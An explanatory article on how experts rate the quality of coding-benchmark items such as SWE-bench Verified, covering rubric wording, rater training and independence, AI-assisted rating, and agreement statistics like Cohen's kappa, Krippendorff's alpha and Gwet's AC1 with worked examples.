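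At the end of the rubric, raters answer yes or no to whether the item has any other major issue, with an optional text box for notes, and rate their overall confidence from 1 to 5. Because the confidence score covers all the answers together, a rater who is sure about the prompt but unsure about the tests has to average the two, and readers can't tell which answer to doubt. OpenAI's published rule for dropping items doesn't use the score. A confidence rating after each question would have been more helpful, for example in deciding which items to send to another expert.

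### Yes/no questions and ordinal scales

OpenAI used a scale with four ordinal levels, meaning levels with an order but no fixed distance between them, to capture more detail than asking only whether each item had a severe flaw. Someone who thinks the 2024 filter was too strict can use the released ratings to drop only the items with a 3, which would be impossible if raters had answered yes or no.

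But more levels create more borders for raters to disagree about. Two raters who choose the same level always fall on the same side of the cut, while the reverse isn't true, so agreement on four levels can never be higher than agreement on the yes/no decision that comes out of them. In this invented example, two raters never choose the same level:

| Item | Rater A | Rater B | A's decision | B's decision | Agreement after the cut |
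|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 1 | Keep | Keep | Yes |
| X | 1 | 0 | Keep | Keep | Yes |
| Y | 1 | 2 | Keep | Drop | No |
| Z | 0 | 3 | Keep | Drop | No |

The raters differ by one level on each of items W, X and Y. They still agree about whether to keep W and X in the benchmark, but they disagree about Y, which OpenAI's rule removes.

The cut hides how serious the disagreement over item Z is. One rater thinks the tests are perfect and the other thinks they are badly wrong, so one of them has probably missed something. After the cut, this looks the same as the mild difference over item Y. Oliva and colleagues merged levels 0 and 1, and levels 2 and 3, before they calculated agreement. That is reasonable if builders use the ratings only to keep or drop items, but those who want to find out why their raters disagree should look at the four levels before merging them.

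The wording of the levels on either side of the cutoff therefore matters more than the number of levels, and OpenAI's wording doesn't clearly separate levels 1 and 2. A prompt can have blanks to fill in, a sensible interpretation and room for ambiguity, so it fits both levels. The levels for the tests differ in whether the tests reject "unusual" or "perfectly reasonable" solutions, but a solution can be both.

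*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives a newer scale for the same kind of flaw, written for two language models instead of human raters. It runs from 1 to 4, with the cutoff between 2 and 3. A 2 means that the tests add only requirements that a careful reader would infer from the issue, such as a standard type of error. A 3 means that they require one valid choice among several, such as an exact message. A 4 means that they check how the developer wrote the fix, for instance by calling a function that the issue doesn't name. To decide between 2 and 3, the judge tries to describe a reasonable correct fix that would fail the tests. If it can, the item gets at least a 3, even if most developers would have written a fix that passes. The judge therefore produces an example instead of guessing how common a solution is. It must still decide what counts as reasonable, but other people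 can inspect the example.

Aggarwal and Hu also tested how much the definitions matter by replacing the full instructions with one paragraph that named the four levels without defining them. Each model then gave the same level as before on only about two-thirds of 138 items, compared with about 90% when the full instructions were repeated. The keep-or-drop decision was much steadier, changing on nine items with the short instructions and six with the repeated full ones. Human raters may behave differently, but the result suggests that fine levels are of little use without careful definitions, and that a yes/no decision can stay stable even with fairly careless ones.

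A different definition can still reverse the verdict on an individual item. Brand and Denain describe an item whose issue reports a fault with negative hours, while its tests also check negative minutes. They counted it as flawed because they were deliberately strict, wanting an upper bound on the number of bad items. On Aggarwal and Hu's scale it would probably get a 2 and stay in the benchmark, since they allow tests to try closely related inputs. Neither reading is careless, and three raters would agree with one another if they all used the same definition, whether strict or lenient.

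Raters may not follow even a clear instruction. For *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a study of automated item checking, two researchers reviewed the SWE-bench items that all three of OpenAI's raters had rated on the same side of the cutoff. They looked for tests that the raters had accepted even though passing them requires an exact error message that the issue doesn't give. OpenAI had told its raters to watch for this fault. The researchers removed 148 of 981 items, either because of this fault or because they couldn't agree with each other.

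Some of those 148 may have been fair. In one of the study's examples, an issue reports that Django's subcommands lose their error formatting, and the test checks for an exact message about an invalid whole number. Python's standard argument parser already produces that message, so a developer who restored the formatting would match it without having to guess the wording. A mechanical rule against exact messages flags this item along with the unfair ones, and someone has to know where the message comes from to tell them apart.

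### What the rubric left out

OpenAI's scaled question about tests, headed "False Negatives", covers only good solutions that fail them. Bad solutions that pass the tests fell under "other major issues". In its announcement, OpenAI gave easily gamed tests as an example of what the free-text field was for, but the question raters saw included no examples.

A "no" to that question is therefore hard to interpret. The rater may have tried and failed to think of a wrong patch that would pass, or may never have considered the possibility. If all three raters answered no, their perfect agreement doesn't show which of these happened.

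The rubric's wording has made the gap easy to overlook. It describes good tests as ones that "cover" all solutions, meaning that they accept them, whereas programmers normally use "coverage" to mean how much of the code's behaviour the tests examine. Oliva and colleagues named the question "Test Coverage Assessment". *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* explains test coverage partly as protection against incorrect solutions that pass, although its Python labels come from OpenAI's raters, who had no scaled question about that. Anyone who uses those labels could easily take "adequate" to mean that experts had checked both that the tests accept correct solutions and that they reject incorrect ones.

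Weak tests did get through. *UTBoost* exposed some by adding test cases, and *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found more without adding any. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so the researchers ran all of each project's existing tests on patches from three tools. On average, 7.8% of the patches that had passed were incorrect. OpenAI's raters would have had trouble noticing this problem because their instructions directed them to the tests in the pull request, not the ones the benchmark would leave out.

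A question about weak tests could mirror the existing one: "Could a patch that doesn't resolve the issue pass these tests? If so, describe it." Yu and colleagues distinguish two weaknesses that a rater could look for. Tests may never run some of the code that the fix affects, or they may run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially right. A tool can check for the first weakness fairly easily. To find the second, a rater has to invent a plausible mistake, which is harder than recognising an unfair demand, and raters would probably miss many cases.

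They would catch some, though. In 2026 OpenAI had engineers review items that an automated filter had flagged in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, and this time it gave low-coverage tests their own category. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that low coverage was the problem reviewers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's items. AI agents that reviewed the same flagged items put the figure at 4.1%. Neither figure is an estimate for the whole benchmark, because the review covered only flagged items.

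The rubric also assumes that the reference solution is correct. Its opening lines state that each pull request successfully solves its issue, and none of its questions are about whether that is true. This is a fair assumption for SWE-bench because each project's maintainers had reviewed and accepted the code. Exam questions usually haven't had such a review, so a rubric for them needs a separate question about whether the reference answer is right. Reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* could at least choose "unsure" when an answer didn't convince them.

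## Choosing and training the experts, and keeping their judgements independent

A rater mostly needs general programming experience to judge whether an issue is clear, because the SWE-bench rubric is about what an engineer could work out from the issue and the code. Judging the tests also takes knowledge of the particular project, since the rater has to think of other ways to fix the fault and decide which are reasonable. OpenAI's 93 raters knew Python but weren't necessarily experts in the projects the items came from. OpenAI gave them time to get to know each codebase.

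A project's maintainers would know more of the possible fixes. But they could be poor judges of whether its issues are clear, because a maintainer may understand a terse bug report only because of years spent working on the code. Builders who can afford both could ask maintainers to judge the tests and capable outsiders to judge the prompts.

Maintainers are also hard to replace. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) gives conditions for drawing conclusions from agreement data. Raters must work independently from the same instructions, and similar people should be available elsewhere. If only three people in the world can rate an item, nobody can use a new group to check whether their agreement comes from the item or from shared habits.

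### Training raters on items with known labels

OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 items very carefully. Every prospective rater then had to pass onboarding tests that used these items, and received detailed feedback. Such onboarding screens out people who misread the rubric and teaches the others to apply it. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to measuring agreement, reports that novices' ratings usually vary more, and become more consistent with feedback, good examples and practice.

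Fifty items give only a rough measure of one person's accuracy. If a rater matches 40 of the 50 labels, the 95% interval for their long-run match rate is 67% to 89%. Builders can keep checking each rater's accuracy by mixing a few labelled items into the real work without telling raters which ones they are.

A bigger problem is that the labels may be wrong. Applicants who disagreed with OpenAI's engineers had to learn the engineers' reading of the rubric or fail. That is reasonable if the engineers were right, but if they overlooked a type of flaw, all 93 raters could have learned to overlook it too.

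Training that teaches raters a wrong rule can raise their agreement while lowering their accuracy. Suppose two raters judge whether each item's tests are fair, and each is right on 80% of items, with independent mistakes. They agree on 68% of items. Training then teaches them to accept any test that checks for an exact error message, but 20% of the items have tests that are unfair for this reason. Both raters now get all of those items wrong and still do as well as before on the rest. Their agreement rises to about 74%, and their accuracy falls to 64%.

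### The SPICE team's attempt to repeat the procedure

Oliva and colleagues tried to repeat OpenAI's procedure on SWE-Gym, a similar but unlabelled set of coding items. They wanted to know whether another team could apply the rubric and whether automating the work would be better. Their seven raters were software engineering researchers, each with at least three years of experience developing software professionally.

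The team spent the first week on calibration. They studied the ratings and written reasons that OpenAI had published, met every day to settle conflicts, and refined their guidelines. They also used a language model to write an introduction to each project's structure and testing practices. Over the next seven weeks they rated 840 items, with two raters for each. A rating usually took 20 to 40 minutes, and a rater who switched to a new project often needed up to two hours to get used to it. The team met at least once a week to discuss conflicts.

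The work took about 882 person-hours, or just over an hour per item. Every week the team calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for prompts and from -0.012 to 0.39 for tests, and never reached 0.67, the usual minimum for usable labels. OpenAI's raters had done little better, with 0.41 for tests and 0.21 or 0.24 for prompts (Oliva and colleagues report both figures). All seven researchers reported significant burnout.

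Oliva and colleagues attribute the disagreement between raters to unfamiliar projects and subjective criteria. Agreement on tests was relatively high in the first week, when many items came from pydantic, a project the team had already discussed in depth. It was lowest in the fourth week, when the team rated items from SQLGlot and lacked the specialist knowledge to judge its tests. They conclude that labelling on this scale is impractical without developers who contribute to each project.

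The weekly figures give this explanation some support. If the team rated about 120 items a week and flagged half of them, sampling error alone would typically give seven weekly alphas a range of about 0.2. The alphas for prompts have a range of 0.22, so their variation may be due to chance. The range for tests is 0.40, which is hard to explain by chance, and tests are where knowledge of the project should matter most. But unfamiliarity doesn't explain why agreement was poor even in the best weeks.

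An unclear rubric could explain that, since the descriptions of levels 1 and 2 overlap. Two teams with different recruitment and training used this rubric, and both had low agreement. But Oliva's team spent a week clarifying the rubric and kept discussing it afterwards. If the wording were the main problem, agreement should have risen as they settled more cases, but agreement on tests fell as they moved to new projects. The pydantic result fits either explanation, because discussing a project in depth teaches raters its code and gives them a shared way of applying the rubric to it.

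Both causes probably contributed, and the raters' written reasons could help separate them. If one rater mentions a function name that the tests require and the other never noticed it, better knowledge of the code might have helped. If both mention it but one gives a 1 and the other a 2, the rubric needs to distinguish those scores more clearly. If they disagree about whether anyone would sensibly choose a different name, they differ in professional judgement, and better wording may not change that. OpenAI has published its raters' reasons, so anyone could sort their disagreements this way.

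### Agreement before discussion

Builders should calculate agreement from the ratings that people made alone. Suppose two raters agree on 70 of 100 items, then talk through the other 30 until they settle each one. Their final labels agree on all 100, but their independent agreement is still 70%. The discussion may well improve the labels if one rater points out something the other missed, but it may also make them worse if the junior rater gives way to the senior one.

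In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff warns that agreement looks deceptively high when raters settle doubts by consensus, know each other well, or receive thorough training that isn't documented. In each case, a new group with only the written instructions might not reach the same agreement. Meetings like those of Oliva's team are therefore fine as training for later items, provided that the decisions go into the written guidelines. The team estimated that using a moderator to settle disagreements would have added 25% to their work.

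Raters who work separately still aren't independent if they all learned the same habits. James notes that experts with similar backgrounds may agree closely while amplifying a bias they share. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* found likely examples of this among the items on which OpenAI's three raters had agreed. Besides the tests for exact error messages, its two reviewers removed 34 prompts, mainly because essential information was behind an external link. The raters had accepted these prompts even though the rubric told them not to follow such links. In one, from the plotting library matplotlib, a user asks what the arguments "False, 1" do, but the code appears only in a linked screenshot.

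The reviewers found the same two patterns in Multi-SWE-bench, a benchmark in seven other programming languages with two raters per item. They removed 136 prompts and 384 sets of tests from it on which both raters had agreed, so OpenAI's raters are not the only ones who make these mistakes. Both patterns probably look normal to developers, because they open links all day and many of them write tests that check exact messages.

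Two people who apply the same mechanical rule will agree about nearly everything, including the cases where the rule is wrong. The reviewers' kappa for what to remove was 0.928, close to the maximum of 1. Yet they removed the Django item, which looks fair because its exact message comes from Python's standard argument parser.

A more varied group of raters would help, such as one that includes professional software testers. Giving raters different jobs would also help. For example, one could attempt the item before seeing the developer's patch. A second team that checks every flag, as in OpenAI's 2026 audit, catches false alarms but not the flaws that everyone in the first team missed.

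### When to show raters a model's attempts or an AI's analysis

A model's failed attempts can be very useful to a rater. If a patch looks right but fails the tests, it may be a valid solution that was unfairly rejected, and the rater doesn't have to invent an example. A rater can also use an AI's analysis to find a line that a tired person would miss. But both can influence the rater's judgement, and if all the raters see the same analysis, their judgements are no longer independent.

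*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect with 410 crowdworkers. In the main experiment, workers chose which themes applied to each of 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw themes chosen by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text marked as coming from an AI, or as highlighted answers.

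Without suggestions, a majority of the five workers chose 40% of GPT-4's themes. With suggestions, that share rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on the format. The share that all five chose rose from 8% to 38% when the answers were already highlighted. Workers felt more confident with suggestions but were no faster.

The suggestions also distorted the evaluation of GPT-4 itself. Its average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missed labels, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as plain text. The same model scored higher because the workers' labels had shifted towards its suggestions. A benchmark builder who lets a model advise the raters and then tests that model could inflate its score in this way without noticing.

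These were crowdworkers making subjective judgements, and Schroeder and colleagues say that experts might resist suggestions better. An engineer can check whether a function name appears in an issue, regardless of what an AI has said about it. Still, a safe procedure takes little effort. Raters first record a judgement from the prompt, the tests and the reference solution. They then see the model's attempts and any AI analysis, and may revise their rating. Builders keep both ratings, using the first to calculate agreement and the second to decide what to do with the item. OpenAI had its reviewers work in this order when it audited SWE-Bench Pro. It would also make sense to hide how many models passed the item until the first rating is in, because a rater who knows that every model failed will look for a flaw.

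### AI models as raters

An AI model can also rate items itself. Oliva and colleagues built a tool called SPICE to do this with OpenAI's rubric, at about $5 per 1,000 items, compared with their estimate of $100,000 for human raters. To rate prompts, SPICE gives a language model the issue text and instructions based on a checklist of reasons OpenAI's raters gave. To rate tests, it uses Aider, an open-source coding assistant that gives the model an overview of the codebase along with the developer's patch and the tests. If the model finds fault with the tests, it must describe a valid patch that they would reject. SPICE runs each question three times and takes the majority answer.

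The team compared SPICE's keep-or-drop verdicts with the majority verdicts of OpenAI's raters on 110 items. Of the several models tested with SPICE, GPT-4o mini agreed most often with the raters on prompts (87.3%), and DeepSeek's reasoning model did on tests (68.5%). GPT-4o mini matched only 41.8% of the verdicts on tests.

Both match rates are weak evidence that SPICE can find flawed items, because a majority of the raters accepted most items. At least one rater flagged 38.3% of the 1,699 prompts, but all three flagged only 61 of them, according to the counts in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*. These counts and the alphas for the labels imply that a majority flagged roughly 12% to 14% of the prompts. A tool that approved every prompt would therefore match the majority about 87% of the time, as often as SPICE did. A tool that approved every test would match about 62% of the time. SPICE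 did six or seven points better than that, which is within the margin of error for 110 items. These baselines are approximate, because the 110 items had a different mix of projects from the full set.

The human raters also often disagreed with each other. All three gave the same keep-or-drop verdict on only 65% of prompts and 58% of tests. On the rest, three other developers could easily have produced the opposite majority. When SPICE's label differs from a two-to-one vote, either SPICE or the majority may be wrong. A matching label may reflect a real flaw in the item, or only that SPICE applies a similar threshold to those two raters. Reporting the match separately for unanimous and split items would be more informative.

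Oliva and colleagues argue that their match rates are lower bounds on how often SPICE is right, since labels on which the tool and the humans agree are probably correct. That doesn't follow, because both can give the same wrong label. The team's own manual check also counts against the claim. Two researchers reviewed SPICE's verdicts and explanations for each of 48 items, and a third settled disagreements. They accepted 93.5% of the verdicts on prompts but only 60% of those on tests, which is below the supposed lower bound of 68.5%. Even these figures may be too high, because the reviewers saw SPICE's answers before judging. They found that SPICE was often too strict and rejected simple but valid tests. When they rejected a verdict on tests, SPICE's three explanations had usually disagreed with each other, so such disagreement is a useful warning sign.

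Evidence from newer models is still inconclusive. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) compared eight model set-ups with OpenAI's prompt ratings, but counted a prompt as unclear if even one rater had flagged it. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 each matched 67% of these labels, while approving every prompt would have matched about 62%. Both were very lenient, catching only 18% and 16% of the flagged prompts. These misses may not matter much, because the raters had disagreed about nine in ten of those prompts. When the two models did flag a prompt, at least one human had flagged it too in 80% or more of cases.

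Badertdinov and colleagues also tried giving a model the developer's patch and tests along with the issue. The model then caught 10% of the flagged prompts, down from 24% with the issue alone. Although this result comes from a model, it adds to the case against letting human raters open the pull request before they judge the prompt.

In October 2026, *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* tested AI raters on items where all the human raters had agreed, after removing suspected mistakes. SPICE, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, scored an F1 of 0.76 at finding unfair tests in the Python items, while the same model with simple instructions scored 0.13. The coding agents Codex and Claude Code, which can explore the whole codebase, scored 0.44 and 0.31.

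One Django item suggests why exploring the code may not help. The issue is a request to deprecate a feature, but the test passes only if the warning has exact wording that the issue doesn't give. The human raters called this unfair. Both agents found that Django's other tests also check for exact warnings, and accepted the requirement as normal practice. Knowing a project's habits can evidently make a rater too forgiving, which is a reason not to rely on maintainers alone to judge tests.

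The best tool in that study, ExLabel, scored 0.79. It stores lessons from past human ratings and uses them to rate new items, so it is good at reproducing those raters' conventions, whether or not the conventions are right. The study also has evidence from outside the ratings. A small model trained on coding items filtered by ExLabel solved 66.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.4% after training on the unfiltered items. This suggests that the filter is useful, although OpenAI's raters had also chosen the items in SWE-bench Verified, so the comparison isn't fully independent of their conventions.

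Builders can avoid some of these problems by using AI raters to find specific faults that people can verify. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which tests AI auditors on scientific benchmarks, compares their findings with flaws that experts had already identified. It calls the result a measure of agreement, not precision, because the auditors may find real flaws that the experts missed. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used AI agents to audit 168 benchmarks and reported critical problems in over 25.7% of the tasks. Experts reviewed the findings, and independent reports, such as fixes other people had proposed, supported some of them. These checks show whether the reported flaws are real, but not how many flaws the agents missed.

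## Measuring agreement and reading the figure

Two raters each pass or flag the same 100 benchmark items. Both pass 90 items, both flag 2, and they split on the other 8, with each rater flagging 4 that the other passes. Three measures correctly describe these ratings but give very different values. Raw agreement is 92%. Cohen's kappa, the best-known measure of agreement beyond chance, is only 0.29. Gwet's AC1, which some researchers report instead of kappa or alongside it, is 0.91.

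### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Raters can score well on it without looking at the items. Each rater in the example passes 94 items and flags 6. If they assigned those labels at random, they would both pass an item 88.36% of the time (0.94 × 0.94) and both flag it 0.36% of the time (0.06 × 0.06), so they would agree on about 88.7% of the items by chance. Their agreement could exceed chance by at most 11.3 percentage points, and it exceeded chance by 3.3.

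Cohen's kappa is the share of the available points that the raters gained:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.920 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29. A kappa of 1 means the raters agree on everything, 0 means they agree as often as random labels would, and a negative value means they agree less often than that.

Now suppose the raters both pass 46 items, both flag 46 and again split on 8. They still agree on 92%, but each flags half the items, so chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.84.

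| | Few flags | Many flags |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters pass | 90 | 46 |
| Both raters flag | 2 | 46 |
| Raters split | 8 | 8 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement in kappa | 88.7% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Share of one rater's flags that the other rater also gives | 33% | 92% |

The last row is the easiest to interpret. With few flags, each rater flags six items and the other confirms only two of them. With many flags, each flags 50 and the other confirms 46. This difference matters to a builder who plans to remove flagged items, but percent agreement does not show it.

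### Coefficients for other designs

Cohen's kappa requires the same two raters on every item, so it doesn't fit a project like OpenAI's, in which 93 developers shared the work and three of them rated each item.

Fleiss' kappa handles this design, as long as every item gets the same number of ratings. It uses the same formula but calculates observed agreement from all pairs of raters on each item, and chance agreement from the raters' pooled label frequencies. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compares benchmarks written in Nordic and Baltic languages with translations of an English one. In each of five languages, three native speakers with professional language expertise judged whether 100 questions depend on knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. The Danish questions came from citizenship and residence exams, so nearly all of them depend on such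 knowledge, and 277 of the 300 ratings were "yes".

The three Danish raters all agreed on 84 questions and split two to one on 16. On a split question, one of the three pairs of raters still agrees, so average pairwise agreement is (84 + 16/3) / 100, or 89.3%. Since 92.3% of all ratings were "yes", chance agreement is 0.923² + 0.077², or 85.8%. Fleiss' kappa is (0.893 − 0.858) / (1 − 0.858), or about 0.25, while AC1 is 0.88.

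The Norwegian raters were unanimous on only 65 questions, but their kappa of 0.44 was higher than the Danish raters' because the Norwegian labels were less lopsided. Their AC1 of 0.60 was lower than the Danish raters'.

Weighted kappa is for two raters using an ordered scale, such as OpenAI's 0 to 3. It counts a disagreement more heavily the further apart the two ratings are. A 0 against a 3 counts three times as much as a 0 against a 1 with linear weights, and nine times as much with quadratic weights. Suppose two raters agree on 84 of 100 items (40 at level 0, 30 at level 1, 10 at level 2 and 4 at level 3) and disagree on 16, with each rater giving the higher rating on 8 of them. If all the disagreements are between 0 and 1, ordinary kappa is 0.74 and quadratic kappa is 0.88. If they are all between 0 and 3, ordinary kappa is 0.76 but quadratic kappa is 0.31.

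In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), the two raters disagreed most often about how easy the models are to obtain and run, but always by one level. Their quadratic kappa was 0.912.

On OpenAI's scale, weighted kappa treats a disagreement between 0 and 1 the same as one between 1 and 2, although only the second crosses the cutoff. Builders should therefore calculate agreement on the keep-or-drop decision separately.

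Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these measures. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

When raters either pass or flag each item, observed disagreement is the share of rating pairs that differ on the same item. Expected disagreement is the share that would differ if someone shuffled all the ratings among the items. Researchers can also use alpha for ordered levels or numbers by changing how they measure the distance between ratings, and they can use it when some ratings are missing. According to *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021), alpha is 0 when raters can't tell the items apart or assign their labels at random from the overall pool.

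Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, its estimate is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of all ratings that are flags. In the first example *p* is 6%, so estimated chance agreement is only 11.3%, and AC1 is (0.920 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) = 0.91. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that this estimate cannot exceed 50%. A weighted version, AC2, covers ordered scales.

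| Coefficient | Raters | Labels | Source of the chance estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | The same two on every item | Unordered | Each rater's own label frequencies |
| Weighted kappa | The same two on every item | Ordered | Each rater's own label frequencies |
| Fleiss' kappa | Any fixed number per item | Unordered | Label frequencies of all raters together |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number, with gaps allowed | Any type | Label frequencies of all raters together |
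| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Unordered | A formula that gives at most 50% |

### The dispute over lopsided labels

The first example shows what statisticians call the kappa paradox. Kappa can be very low even when raters almost always agree, if one label is much more common than the other. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* reports an extreme case, in which two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models and kappa was 0.00. This happens when one rater gives every model the same score and the other gives that score to all but one. The study also reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which the raters agreed on all 14 models, but this must be a mistake. With perfect agreement, kappa is 1 if the raters used more than one score, and undefined if they used only one, because the formula then divides zero by zero.

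Kilem Gwet, the statistician who devised AC1, blames kappa's estimate of chance agreement. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) summarises his objection that kappa bases this estimate on the label frequencies in all the ratings, as if every rating were a guess, although raters who looked at the items didn't guess on all of them. The paper contrasts this with an earlier view from Helena Kraemer and colleagues, who wrote in 2002 that high reliability is very hard to achieve with any measure when the subjects are all much alike. On their view, a low kappa correctly shows that the raters had few differences to detect and didn't detect them consistently.

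The two sides partly disagree about what reliability means. *Do Not Force Agreement* (2016), a reply to Krippendorff, defends the common view that reliability coefficients indicate how much coders agree, and calls his definition arbitrary. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) reports that a growing number of authors have complained since 2013 about paradoxes in both kappa and alpha.

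AC1 can be positive even when raters label at random, as Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement*. In the first example, two raters who each flagged 6% of the items at random would have an expected kappa of 0 and an expected AC1 of 0.87. The real raters' AC1 of 0.91 is barely higher, so it is not evidence that they could recognise a flawed item.

The table below shows how both coefficients change when the same raters judge different items. The raters are the invented experts from the discussion of sample sizes, who catch 80% of flawed items, wrongly flag 10% of sound ones, and make mistakes independently.

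| Share of items truly flawed | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 0.49 | 0.50 | 89% |
| 10% | 81% | 0.31 | 0.73 | 47% |
| 2% | 82% | 0.10 | 0.77 | 14% |

Gwet's side can argue that the fall in kappa does not mean the raters are worse, since the experts are equally skilled in every row. Kraemer's side can point to the last column, where false alarms make up more of the flags as flawed items become rarer. A builder who acts on those flags will remove mostly sound items. As the share of false alarms grows, kappa falls but AC1 rises.

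For checking benchmark items, kappa or alpha seems the better main figure, because the builders want to know whether another expert would confirm a flag. Either is easy to misread on its own, though, and AC1 doesn't fix that. Menzner and Leidner stress that the coefficients measure different things. They recommend choosing the main one in advance and reporting it with the percent agreement, the frequency of each label and at least one alternative. Reporting how often a second rater confirms a flag would also help, and that rate requires no assumptions about chance agreement.

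If every rater gives every item the same label, no coefficient can show whether they would recognise a flaw. *Whose Safety?* (2026) faced a case like this when comparing two AI models' labels on a set of papers that all focused on race by design. Kappa was undefined, so it reported percent agreement and AC1. Builders can mix in labelled items to check individual raters, and these are especially useful here if some of them are flawed.

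### Krippendorff's alpha for the SWE-bench labels

Oliva and colleagues used OpenAI's published ratings to calculate an alpha of 0.41 for the keep-or-drop verdicts on tests. For the verdicts on prompts, they report 0.24 in their paper's introduction and 0.21 in a later section, without explaining the difference.

Oliva and colleagues chose alpha partly because they believed it copes with unbalanced classes, whereas Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa can be misleadingly low. That is wrong for these labels. Menzner and Leidner show that when every item has the same number of ratings, alpha and Fleiss' kappa differ only by a small-sample correction. For pass-or-flag labels, their result can be written as:

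alpha = Fleiss' kappa + (1 − Fleiss' kappa) / *M*

Here *M* is the total number of ratings. In the example with 100 items and two raters, *M* is 200, and the correction raises the figure from 0.291 to 0.294. OpenAI collected 5,097 ratings on each question, so the correction there is less than 0.0002. Lopsided labels therefore lower alpha just as much as they lower Fleiss' kappa.

James's guide makes a similar mistake when it rates alpha as less sensitive to imbalance than Fleiss' kappa. It also treats alpha and Cohen's kappa as identical for two raters with complete data, but they are only approximately equal, and only when both raters flag items equally often.

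OpenAI's own labels show the effect of imbalance. All three developers gave the same verdict on about 65% of the prompts and 58% of the tests, so two of them agreed on average about 77% of the time on prompts and 72% on tests. Alpha is still much lower for prompts because flags were rarer. The agreement rates and alphas imply that about 18% of the prompt ratings were flags, compared with about 39% of the test ratings. If flags had been as common for prompts as for tests, the same 77% agreement would have given an alpha of about 0.5. Unlike alpha, AC1 is higher for prompts than for tests, at roughly 0.67 and 0.47.

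The prompt labels are still unreliable. When one developer flagged a prompt as unclear, a second developer did too only 35% to 38% of the time, depending on which alpha is right, so most other developers would probably disagree with a single developer's flag. For tests, a second developer agreed with a flag about 64% of the time.

### Cut-offs for an acceptable figure

Many papers interpret kappa with a scale that J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. It labels agreement slight for values up to 0.20, fair from 0.21 to 0.40, moderate from 0.41 to 0.60, substantial from 0.61 to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these divisions were arbitrary, though they thought the scale would be a useful guide. Researchers still use it, as in *Whose Safety?* (November 2026).

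Krippendorff's standard for alpha is stricter. He advises relying on data only if alpha is at least 0.800, and drawing only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.800. Oliva and colleagues use his lower limit but give it as 0.64, 0.66 and 0.67 in different places, though the difference doesn't affect any of their results. The alpha of 0.41 for OpenAI's ratings of tests is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale but unacceptable by Krippendorff's standard, so how usable the same labels sound depends on which standard an author cites.

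Any fixed cut-off for kappa can mislead. In the table of invented experts, kappa is "moderate" on the first benchmark, "fair" on the second and "slight" on the third, although the experts are equally skilled on all three. If a benchmark has few flaws, a builder who demands a kappa of at least 0.667 could reject careful raters.

Landis and Koch's bands certainly shouldn't be applied to AC1, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also warns against this. The raters who flagged a random 6% of the items had an AC1 of 0.87, which the bands would label "almost perfect" agreement.

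How much agreement builders need also depends on how they will use the labels. If they want to estimate the flaw rate of a whole benchmark, individual mistakes matter less, because builders who know how often their raters err can correct the total. If they use the labels to decide which items to delete, every mistake affects the benchmark. James cites work by Wong and colleagues that proposes replacing universal cut-offs with a comparison against a repeat of the same rating exercise. For benchmark items, that could mean giving a second group of experts the same rubric and a random subset of the items. This takes more work than applying a standard cut-off, but it directly tests whether other experts would make the same decisions.

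### Intervals

An agreement coefficient comes from a sample of items, so it needs a confidence interval. Very few builders report one, and Klie's survey of text datasets found none. The bootstrap is a simple way to get one. A computer draws items at random from the sample, with replacement, until it has as many as before, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. Each item keeps all its ratings. The computer then calculates the coefficient for the new sample and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting coefficients is the confidence interval.

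In the first example, the kappa of 0.29 has an interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.6. In the second, the kappa of 0.84 has an interval of about 0.7 to 0.95. The first interval is much wider because that kappa depends heavily on the two items that both raters flagged. If the sample had contained none or five such items, kappa would have been very different.

Thellmann and colleagues had the same problem. Their Danish kappa was 0.25, with a bootstrap interval of −0.05 to 0.51 (5,000 samples). The published totals imply that only 18 of the 100 questions got even one "no", and that all three raters said "no" to just two. These are too few to tell whether the Danish raters could reliably identify a question that needs no local knowledge. The interval for AC1 is much narrower, 0.81 to 0.93, but that mostly reflects how consistently the raters said "yes".

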